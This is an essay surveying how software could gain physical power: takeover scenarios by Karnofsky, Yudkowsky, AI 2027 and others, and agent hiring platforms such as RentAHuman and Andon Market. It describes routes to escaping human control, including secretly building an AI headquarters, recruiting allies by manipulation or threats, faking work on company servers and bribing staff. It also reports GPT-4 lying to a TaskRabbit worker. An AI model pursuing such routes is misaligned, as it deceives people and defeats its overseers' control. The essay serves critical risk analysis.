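# How Software Could Gain Physical Power: Hired and Deceived People, Hacked Infrastructure, Robots and Automated Factories

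## What would count as physical power for a computer program?

Physical leverage is a software system's ability to bring about chosen changes in the physical world, by any means. It matters mostly because some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could one day overpower humanity. They have to explain how a program running on servers would come to command people, machines, buildings and electricity. Proposed explanations range from hiring workers over the internet to running automated factories. Critics reply that physical work is slow, machines break, and people can cut the power.

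Most AI systems today take in text, images and files, and produce the same, plus commands to other software. Within those limits they have become very capable. As of December 2026, the best AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs for it, and defines an agent's "time horizon" as the task length at which it would succeed half the time. In March, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.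 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

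Software suits AI agents because a computer can check the result. Their progress on other remote work has been slower. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered. The best score in July 2026 was 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began less than a year before, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so an agent that mastered them all might still be unable to take over a whole digital profession.

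All of this happens on screens and moves no physical objects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving vehicles as the notable exception.

### From remote work to power

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues at length that a system able to do any job a remote worker can do could, for that reason, come to overpower people. Earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence that invents unheard-of weapons. Karnofsky wanted an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence, so he assumed AI with roughly human abilities, which "can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do".

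Karnofsky's argument rests on how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Training a system takes far more computing than running it. Adapting estimates from a report by Cotra, he supposed that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of computing used in training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the system could use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find more efficient ways to run themselves, until their "virtual economy" matched the human one. Karnofsky thinks they could then probably find some property safe from shutdown and build up the means to win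 a fight. He thinks we should worry about the copies just as we should worry about a huge population of skilled humans on another planet attacking civilisation using only the internet.

The first half of this argument is about work, and the second half is about a contest. These are different things.

Work mostly takes place among people who cooperate. The client wants the job done, the bank wants its fee, and the courier firm wants the parcel to arrive. A remote worker can rent a warehouse without seeing it only because a landlord, a power company and a court system do their jobs. If they learned that the tenant meant them harm, they would stop cooperating and look for whatever would hurt the tenant most. Freelance benchmarks don't test workers against this kind of opposition, such as a client who tries to get the freelancer's bank account frozen.

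*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of its conditions for control is "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with the disturbances that get in the way. For someone doing a job, the disturbances are things like a broken link or a vague instruction. An opponent is also a disturbance, but one that studies its target and adapts. A system could therefore have enough variety to do every job on the market but too little to deal with an opponent.

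Other writers also treat ability as one ingredient among several. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that effective power depends on autonomy, resources, delegated authority, coordination and the surrounding institutions as well as cognitive skill. They offer this as a way to organise the question, without numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists, separately from capabilities, an environment in which the system has or can gain "the access and opportunity to cause harm". The ability to do every remote job also isn't necessary for dangerous influence, because a fairly limited system could do great damage if its owners put it in charge of something vital.

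Still, the inference has some basis. Armies depend on engineering, logistics, accounting and research, and whoever does those better usually has an edge. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra takes this idea further by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans left. AI reaches "adequacy" when output would no longer fall to zero, "parity" when losing the humans would reduce output less than losing the AI, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the humans. Cotra expects that AI with supremacy in producing AI itself, from chip factories to power plants, would win practically any physical contest with a measurable result, because that production requires such a wide range of physical skills.

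At that point the gap between working and prevailing closes, or nearly closes. But Cotra's condition already includes the robots, mines and factories, so we can't use her argument to show how a system with only a remote worker's skills would acquire them, and Karnofsky's inference needs that step.

### Four levels of physical leverage

"Physical power" is too broad to be useful as a single idea. It helps to separate it into four levels, because people often treat evidence of one level as evidence of another.

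The lowest level is a single physical effect, such as a courier delivering a parcel that a program ordered. Software does this millions of times a day, so a program doesn't need a body to affect the world. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point, describing a body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, organisations and human operators. But a delivered parcel shows little power beyond that single effect, because the courier was willing, nobody objected, and the account may be closed tomorrow.

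Disruption means stopping or damaging a physical system without being able to run it for one's own ends, such as stopping a pump so that a street has no water. Disruption is generally easier than operation, because one wrong command can halt a pump, while supplying a town takes many correct commands in a row. It can still be a disaster. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control of what they care about through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of it. But causing a disaster doesn't mean the AI wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, once described a conflict with a powerful AI as at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, answered that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to keep its machines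 running.

Durable control means keeping and using physical assets over time against people who try to take them back. A tenant has durable control of a workshop, for example, if they can keep running it after the landlord changes the locks, the utility cuts the power and the bailiffs arrive. Karnofsky's version in Cold Takes is an "AI headquarters", a property where AI systems can safely run servers and factories and build military equipment. He suggests that such a place might survive by being dangerous to attack, as some small countries do. If so, the ability to cause disruption could help AI systems hold a site they would otherwise lose. A rented building full of servers doesn't count as durable control unless the software could keep it running when someone came to switch it off.

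Self-sufficiency is the most demanding level. In an earlier post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their physical infrastructure, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, construct buildings and keep power stations running. Yamakawa (2024) similarly holds that the capacity to sustain oneself in the physical world "differs fundamentally" from intellectual capability.

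These levels don't quite build on one another. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for key physical tasks, as human rulers always have. Automated industry could also become self-sufficient while people keep control of it. If companies automated every mine, chip plant and power station, that industry might carry on if humanity vanished, even though any owner could still shut it down. Cotra's definition concerns a world without people, so it doesn't settle what happens when people are present and object.

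A dispute over human extinction turned on just this point. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described his team's study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons;
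- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without human support.

If any of these were missing, Vermeer wrote, the project would fail. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that people who have lost control will probably not get it back, so an AI system could take as long as it needed to achieve the rest. On that view, durable control is the decisive level, and self-sufficiency can come later. The reply seems right about the order of events, but it assumes that control would last once won. An AI that still needed human workers would have to keep control while those workers had strong reasons to stop working.

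### The routes and their vocabulary

Writers on the subject have proposed five main ways an AI system could gain physical power. It could pay people to do physical jobs. It could deceive, persuade or threaten people into acting for it. It could break into the computers that run infrastructure. It could use existing robots, vehicles and drones; RAND has warned that a single software update might be enough to put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI systems. Or it could run factories in which robots build more robots, allowing it to expand from a small foothold.

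A human proxy is a person who acts physically for a software system, knowingly or not, whether for pay, from belief, by deception or under threat. A courier with a sealed box can be a proxy without suspecting it. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses an extreme case, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work using an AI's knowledge, while it tells them exactly what to do. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that the people would put up with it.

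Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and networks that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and production lines. An intruder who gets into a water company's billing system can read the bills, but needs access to the OT to move water. Most OT systems control machines through programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, which are small industrial computers that read sensors and switch machines on and off. In a waterworks, a PLC might read the level in a tank and start the pump when the level drops too low, so an intruder who can change the PLC's instructions can change what the pump does.

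Friction is any practical obstacle that slows a route, raises its cost or blocks it. Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. When he visited six years earlier, the robots worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't think any major breakthrough was missing, at least in the hardware. He isn't sure exactly what held the robots back, but guesses it was some mix of reliability, repairs, human upkeep and thin margins. Friction also affects the four levels differently. Causing a single physical effect requires overcoming friction once, but keeping durable control of a site requires overcoming it every day, including any that opponents add.

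### Means without motives

We can study how an AI system could gain physical power without settling the much-disputed question of whether it would ever seek it. Vermeer's team at RAND asked only whether an AI could succeed in causing extinction, and left open whether it would try. Karnofsky also put motives aside, and thought the ability alone was reason for concern, since very few things could end civilisation even if they "tried".

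An AI system's means of gaining physical power can usefully be examined separately from its aims. A person could supply the goal, in which case the system's own aims would hardly matter, but the routes to physical power would be the same. If every route were closed, the danger of a physical takeover would be small whatever the system's aims. If a route were open, a takeover would be possible, but its likelihood would still be unknown.

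The separation does not hold in one place, because Karnofsky's arithmetic depends on his premise that AI systems coordinate with one another against humanity. Several hundred million copies might amount to an army if they shared a goal, but otherwise they would be remote workers, many of them working for the people trying to stop the rest.

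## How do takeover scenarios describe the first steps into the physical world?

Takeover scenarios have grown longer since 2008, but their writers tend to quantify how much the AI could think and seldom what it would have to buy, move or guard.

### Early stories

The best-known early story comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI works out how to design molecules that do a chosen job. It emails the designs to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and ship them. It then finds someone on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing them. The mixture works as a crude, microscopic machine that takes instructions and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still. Eventually the AI has molecular nanotechnology, meaning general-purpose manufacturing at the scale of molecules.

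In this story the AI needs very little human help. The laboratory thinks it has an ordinary customer and the helper doesn't need to know what is in the vials, so hardly anyone gets a chance to refuse. Yudkowsky imagined a turnaround of about a week. An AI thinking a million times faster than a person would experience that week as roughly 19,500 years, and he conceded that with so much time he would probably think of something better himself. The story includes no number of attempts for the mixing and no plan for a failed first batch, and nearly all the difficulty is in getting from a crude machine to a better one.

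In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, asked readers of an online forum for other stories. It wanted ways for an AI to get "from being on an internet-connected computer to controlling substantial physical resources", preferably with technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years.

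One reader proposed that the AI could spread through insecure computers, steal the keys that software companies use to sign their updates, and eventually operate factory robots. Another proposed that it could run a very successful company. A sceptic asked whether an AI chief executive would really control the company or would only have the freedom that normally comes with the job, which includes negotiating a merger but not hiring scientists to mass-produce nerve gas.

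Someone else answered with a parody set in 1920, in which an AI sells arithmetic over the telephone. No human with a slide rule can compete, so the AI ends up doing the financial calculations of every big company and takes over the world. Computers did take over that work, but the owners kept their companies. The parody shows a real weakness in many of these stories, which assume that an AI that is useful to people with resources will come to command those resources.

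The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more systematic account in *Superintelligence* (2014), which described a set of "cognitive superpowers". As Karnofsky summarises them in Cold Takes, an AI with these powers could improve its own design, hack software across the world, manipulate people, earn vast wealth, out-plan its opponents and develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build. Only the weapons are physical objects. They are assumed to be easy to build, but someone would still have to provide the workshop.

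Toby Ord, also a philosopher, gives a reason to think a program with the other powers would also get the workshop. He points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to get millions of other people to fight for them, not by bodily strength. These examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks a mind without a body must be harmless, but they are weaker evidence that the method would work for a program. These men rose inside parties, armies and tribes that already had weapons, and their followers knew them as people. They are also the ones who succeeded, and many other persuasive would-be conquerors failed.

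### Karnofsky's population and its headquarters

Karnofsky's 2022 argument stands out because he calculated how many copies there could be, and his sum fits on one line. Suppose training the system takes *C* operations and running one copy takes *r* operations per second. The computing used in training could then run *N* copies for a time *T*, where

N = C / (r × T) = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸

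With *T* set to a year, this gives his 300 million or so copies, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The result depends only on *T* and the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run a copy. The original hardware could run 30 million copies at once if each needed ten times as much compute, or more than a billion if it had done the training in a hundred days.

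*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a later and detailed fictional forecast, provides a rough check on Karnofsky's figure. In one version, by February 2028 the leading company runs 400,000 copies of its best system at 75 times human speed, which equals 30 million workers at human speed. That is a tenth of Karnofsky's figure but still a huge workforce, so the claim that a large population of AI workers could appear quickly doesn't depend on the exact inputs.

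Karnofsky recognizes that people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers, so his appendix describes how AI systems could set up an "AI headquarters". The systems first recruit human allies by manipulating them, threatening them, or promising to treat them well once AI is in charge. They give these allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies rent servers and acquire property. Because the site officially belongs to people, the authorities would find it hard to notice anything wrong. The AI systems there earn more money, buy more land and computers, and build factories. Eventually they attack, and AI systems elsewhere join in.

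In his variations, the systems might fake their work on a company's own servers and use the server farm as their headquarters while its owners think all is well. They might already operate enough military drones to defend some territory, or strike a deal with a government. Even if people ran very few human-level systems, one that escaped could copy itself onto hacked servers and start recruiting. An outsider might see only a group of people renting computers to trade on the financial markets.

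Karnofsky gives numbers for the population, but he doesn't say how many allies the AI systems would need, what the property would cost, how long the secret would have to hold or how large an attack the site would have to survive. He calls the appendix "necessarily speculative" and means it as a set of examples. He does write that AI systems could keep a huge population in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, and that claim can be tested with his own figures.

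Three hundred million copies at 10¹⁴ operations per second each need 3 × 10²² operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ at most, so running all the copies would take 30 million of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that 2.5 million such chips draw 2 gigawatts. At that rate the headquarters would need about 24 gigawatts, roughly the output of two dozen large nuclear reactors and too much to hide underground. Chips ten times as efficient would reduce this to 2.4 gigawatts, still more than the whole network of data centres that *AI 2027* gives its leading company in late 2025. A million copies would need only about 80 megawatts, a fairly ordinary amount for a power company to supply to a data centre.

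So with hardware anything like today's, a secret headquarters could house a large organisation but hardly a rival civilisation. Karnofsky's answer would be to spread the copies over many sites, including some on other people's machines. That would help hide them, but those on other people's machines would again depend on the owners, which is the problem the headquarters was supposed to solve.

Karnofsky's explanation of how the site would be defended has a similar gap. The small countries in his comparison have citizens, borders and trading partners. A private site would first go through a period when it was suspicious enough to raid and too weak to resist, and he doesn't say how long this would last.

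### Scenarios in which people hand over the keys

In *AI 2027*, governments give the AI land, so it doesn't need to acquire property secretly. In the story, the leading American system, Agent-5, might be able to launch a coup near the end of 2027, but it holds back because people could still "pull the plug". Instead it gives excellent advice and trades favours. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AI does the planning and ordinary regulations don't apply. The high pay attracts people who have lost their jobs, and Agent-5 tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each part of a factory. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

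Kokotajlo and colleagues also estimate how fast robots could be built, in an alternative ending where people keep control of the AI. The United States builds about a million cars a month. If the leading company bought a tenth of the car factories and converted them, it might make 100,000 robots a month, or one for every car not built. In this ending, production of new robots of all kinds is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of 2028, a few months after the conversion starts.

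The writers admit that this is faster than any past conversion of assembly lines. They find it plausible because AI systems would tell each worker over a call exactly which part goes where, while also chasing every supplier. As a precedent, they cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it with "a massive grain of salt". The argument does at least concern factories, but much of the speed depends on how much faster a production line can run under better management, and one data centre is thin evidence for that.

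*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tries to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen. It sorts the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. In its stories of war between states and of robotics companies fighting governments, people build the robot fleets before things go wrong.

In one story of an AI that acts on its own intent, the law and strong public distrust initially limit its physical reach. People expect general-purpose AI to stay inside special facilities, where it may run robots freely. Outside, it acts through the facility's employees, who spend most of their time carrying out its instructions. Many of them realise that robots could do the same work if the law allowed it. Companies run this way do so well that people entrust them with more and more decisions.

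The break comes through a different system, which picks content for a social media company. It emails a robotics firm to ask for drones and humanoid robots that can play sports for its viewers, and the firm supplies them at a discount as a publicity stunt. One of the robots carries a bag of cash to an impressionable employee at another company, who copies a general-purpose AI for the system. These steps are small and easy to picture. The social media system then asks its new copy to take over the internet, and it does. Critch and Tsimerman spend more words on the bribe than on the seizure of the internet and many of the world's robots, although the seizure is much harder. The machines win the war that follows, but only with the help of a minority of humanity, including the staff of the firm that made the robots.

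Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The middle part of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video retelling, collects passages from the story. Sable runs on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. It later breaks into its maker's systems to replace a smaller model with a version of its own choosing, and builds another version that specialises in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves.

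The figures in these passages measure thinking, as the 19,500 years did in 2008. For physical action, the book lists options without giving figures. An AI could pay people, manipulate them, hack systems, move markets, or get access to laboratories and machines. Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard the lack of figures as a fault. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story "isn't a prediction", and that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few such choices. They think the outcome is easier to predict because many paths lead to it. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they made the story especially slow and easy to follow, and that a realistic one might have jumped straight to superintelligence.

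### Is nanotechnology a shortcut?

If an AI could get molecular nanotechnology from a few parcels and one helper, it could skip most of the labour that the other scenarios require, and it would not need zones, a payroll or a headquarters. How much labour a takeover would need therefore depends heavily on whether this route is possible.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, looked into its history in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The title refers to the self-copying machines in a later version of Yudkowsky's story. The underlying idea comes from Eric Drexler, who proposed molecule-sized factories that would build products piece by piece. A factory that could also copy itself would soon multiply into a vast number of factories.

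In the early 2000s, a group of researchers called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build nanofactories. They planned to place atoms on a diamond surface, then build complex structures, then do this on a large scale. They hoped to finish those stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

As far as titotal could tell, all their publications were theoretical. In one study they simulated a tool that had to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and release them. A tool this small has to bond with its cargo to hold it, and the cargo may then stay stuck to the tool. With germanium at the tip, the placement failed in four runs out of five, and with silicon it failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

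Only one team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, did experiments. After ten months they had a few blurred images of the diamond surface and no way to check whether a placement had worked, so they switched to silicon. titotal guesses that at the current rate of research, factories like Drexler's are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. An earlier forecast was too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest.

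Researchers have since reported control over both position and chemistry when building carbon structures by mechanical force, in a paper quoted in the mailing-list post *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*. Their result weakens the part of titotal's case that rested on failure at the first stage. It doesn't address the later stages, in which a machine has to make thousands of placements in a row and then build a copy of itself.

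titotal expects AI to speed up the theory more than the laboratory work, where somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. An AI that relied on people in a laboratory would move at their pace. To do without them, it would need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build.

A commenter objected that the real question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. The commenter guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only 5% for one made of diamond-like material. titotal's view of the physics was not so different. titotal put the chance for diamond-like material somewhere between 0 and 10%, and was more than 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible.

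Takeover scenarios differ on who does the physical work. The commenter thought that people in the laboratory wouldn't slow things down much, because they would only do the manual work, and that a special automated laboratory might take less than a year. But the commenter was assuming a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal replied that some of the servants would surely tip somebody off, and that an AI able to prevent this by mind control would hardly need nanotechnology. I think this is the strongest point in the exchange.

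 An AI that commands a nation already has the physical leverage that the shortcut was meant to provide.

Guesses like these are about as far as the public debate has gone. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how good AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes defining a technology exactly, stating how many AI workers there are and what machines they can use, and then estimating the time or resources needed. Such work can succeed, as it did in 1903 when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and it knows of only one public study of the kind it wants, which is about energy.

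### Predicting the winner without the moves

The complaint applies well beyond nanotechnology. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover "typically do not spell out the concrete physical pathways". Chin's own outline, based on a fictional scenario, goes from a superintelligent AI to bioweapons and drones, and then to extinction. According to Chin, the detail is thin because people who worry about superintelligence mostly want to prevent it or give it the right aims, and a precise account of the disaster helps with neither.

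The standard reply is that asking for every step of an AI takeover is like asking for a chess champion's moves in advance. Yudkowsky gave the classic version in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat a weaker grandmaster. Likewise, you can predict that a friend driving you through a strange city will get you to the airport, even if you can't predict the turns. For this you need to know that your friend wants to get you there, plans well enough and knows the city.

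The logic is sound, and it shows that a danger can be real before anyone has written out the plan. But the airport prediction also depends on a car, fuel and open roads, which Yudkowsky didn't need to mention because everyone takes them for granted. People disagree about whether an AI on a server would have a comparable means of acting in the physical world.

Chess hides the same assumption. Both players start with equal pieces, both see the whole board, and neither can change the rules. When the pieces are unequal, skill stops deciding everything. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, whose rating was only about 1,100, played the engine Stockfish with various head starts:

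| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game |
| A rook | 2% |
| Two bishops | 50% |
| The queen | 90% |

Titotal put the odds of winning an even game at one in a million or worse. A big enough material advantage made up for an enormous difference in skill, but an advantage of one knight made no visible difference.

Others have relied too heavily on the argument that a large enough handicap defeats a stronger player. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post, estimates that a grandmaster should reliably crush AlphaZero, another very strong program, if AlphaZero started without its queen. Engines trained for that handicap have since made the estimate look doubtful. About a decade ago, the best engine was roughly level with grandmasters in fast games when it gave up a knight. Now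 engines are getting close to level without a queen. A player explains in the chess-forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the handicap engines are trained to exploit human weaknesses rather than to look for the objectively strongest move. A system that understands its opponents well can therefore overcome a larger disadvantage than one would expect from the piece count.

An AI doesn't have to be better than people at everything to beat them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that the chess engine misjudges some positions that people understand but still beats human players.

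But a chess engine without its queen still controls fifteen pieces, and its opponent isn't allowed to unplug it. An AI on rented servers starts with resources that belong to its opponents. Outside chess, the lack of fixed rules and full information could help either side. A cleverer player might find moves that people don't know exist, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect in fields that people understand poorly. People can cut the power, freeze an account or pass a law. The chess comparison can't settle which of these matters more, so the prediction has to rest on what each side controls at the start and how fast that could change.

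Epoch AI suggests studying this by assuming a billion AI systems that merely match the best human experts at nearly all mental work, and asking what they could build. This avoids having to predict what a superintelligence would do. If those systems could do it in a few years, much smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, the remaining question would be what the extra intelligence would add. Karnofsky's calculation applies this method to the population, and the same could be done for a headquarters, including its costs, power supply and staff.

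The remaining argument is that there are many possible routes to physical power. If there were twenty independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But if all twenty also depended on one shared step with a 10% chance of success, the chance that any would work could not exceed 10%, however many routes there were.

In most of these scenarios, the AI needs people to act for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky's AI needs someone to mix the vials, and Karnofsky's systems need allies to buy the property. Agent-5 needs factory workers who follow instructions through their glasses, and the AI in Critch and Tsimerman's facilities needs employees. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines powerful AI as having no body but being able to direct people and order materials. Existing robots might replace some of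 these people. Until they do, the routes are far from independent, because the chance of each one working depends on how readily people will do physical work for a program.

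## Can software hire people to do physical work?

The simplest way for a program to get physical work done is to pay people, and if the work is legal, it can do so openly. An employer has to find a worker, describe the task, pay, check the result and deal with any problems. In 2026, AI agents did some version of each of these, but they used people's money, accounts and contracts.

The famous early example is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the research group that later became METR tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, asked the model if it was a robot, it answered that it had trouble seeing, and the worker solved the puzzle. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and also operated the browser because the model couldn't. The job was also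 done entirely on a screen. The test showed that a model could write a convincing message to a worker, but it showed very little about whether a model could handle the rest of hiring someone.

### A marketplace for agents

RentAHuman tries to let software handle the whole hiring process. Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the site on 1 February 2026, after a day and a half of AI-assisted coding, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, invites visitors to "Give your AI a body." Through a programming interface, an agent can search for workers by skill, place and hourly rate and book one without opening a web page. The client sets the task and the proof required, and either picks a worker or lets the agent choose. A third party holds the payment in escrow until the client approves the proof.

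The site has always claimed to have many workers. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that in its early days the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, while researchers could see only 83 profiles. The claimed total passed 500,000 within weeks, according to heise online's *Rent a human*, and reached 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In early December the site's front page showed 787,000. All these totals come from the company. If they count the same thing, sign-ups had almost stopped by the second half of the year.

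Finished jobs are much harder to find. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 listings visible on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, because one listing can call for hundreds of people, usually to follow a social media account. Clients had filled at most about 300 places and had received at least a hundred applications for each place filled. Of 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing required and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

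Other attempts had similar results. Landes describes a $40 job to collect something from a post office, which drew 30 applicants but was not completed. A reporter who spent two days trying to earn money on the site made nothing. According to speckx's *RentAHuman Platform Review*, most of the gigs involved hyping AI startups. Plenty of people were willing to work for a program, but few clients, human or software, carried a job through to payment.

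It's also unclear how many of those clients were programs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings had come through channels built for software, but people can use those channels too, so an agent didn't necessarily decide to post them. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) later audited 779 tasks found on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Only 72 were labelled as having an agent or bot as the client, and those came from 20 display names. But the labels are unreliable, since in February every listing that had come through the software channels was labelled "human". The two shares, about a third and a tenth, are therefore rough measures of different things, and neither measures how often an agent hired someone without a person asking it to.

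Mehta and Deshkumar found the clearest example of an agent's listing, though the task was trivial. An agent account offered to pay someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 and hand him a cold Pepsi. A stranger could have followed these instructions without further detail, but David would be there to receive the drink and could see for himself whether it had come.

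By the autumn the site was still running but still small. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, though he had placed the offer himself. In Porto, someone took €9 to walk in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, without learning why. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings came from people who run or use agents, and that the jobs were basic because the site was concentrating on "tasks anyone can do". YeckehZaare found that about half the tasks required physical action and that clients had cancelled 404 of the 779. One rival site had one listing and another had none. When YeckehZaare checked the two rivals again in August, the first had no open jobs and the second had four.

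This is weak evidence about what agents could do, because few people had given them a reason to hire anyone. It is better evidence that some workers will do an odd, harmless errand for a few euros with no explanation, which makes them human proxies in the simplest sense. But each job produced a one-off physical effect, and nobody had to organise several jobs into something larger.

### Shops with an AI manager

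Running a shop is closer to what the takeover scenarios require, because it involves coordinating jobs over months. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems in real businesses, first worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model chose stock and set prices, while people filled the shelves. Wall Street Journal reporters who tried an AI-run vending machine talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

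In 2025, several agents in the AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, also organised a story reading in a San Francisco park and invited people to it. People came, but a human volunteer hosted the event.

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a larger test. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a shop and make a profit. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and works through email, a phone line and security cameras (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

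Hiring tradespeople went well. blooloop's *Andon Market* describes how Luna found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone and paid them after the job. Il Sole 24 Ore says hiring them was fairly simple, since it took an email and an invoice, but that interviewing shop staff was Luna's weak point. A plausible reason is that painters bring their own tools, know what a finished wall looks like and have a reputation to protect, so it matters little that the client can't see the wall. A shop assistant's work depends much more on the manager.

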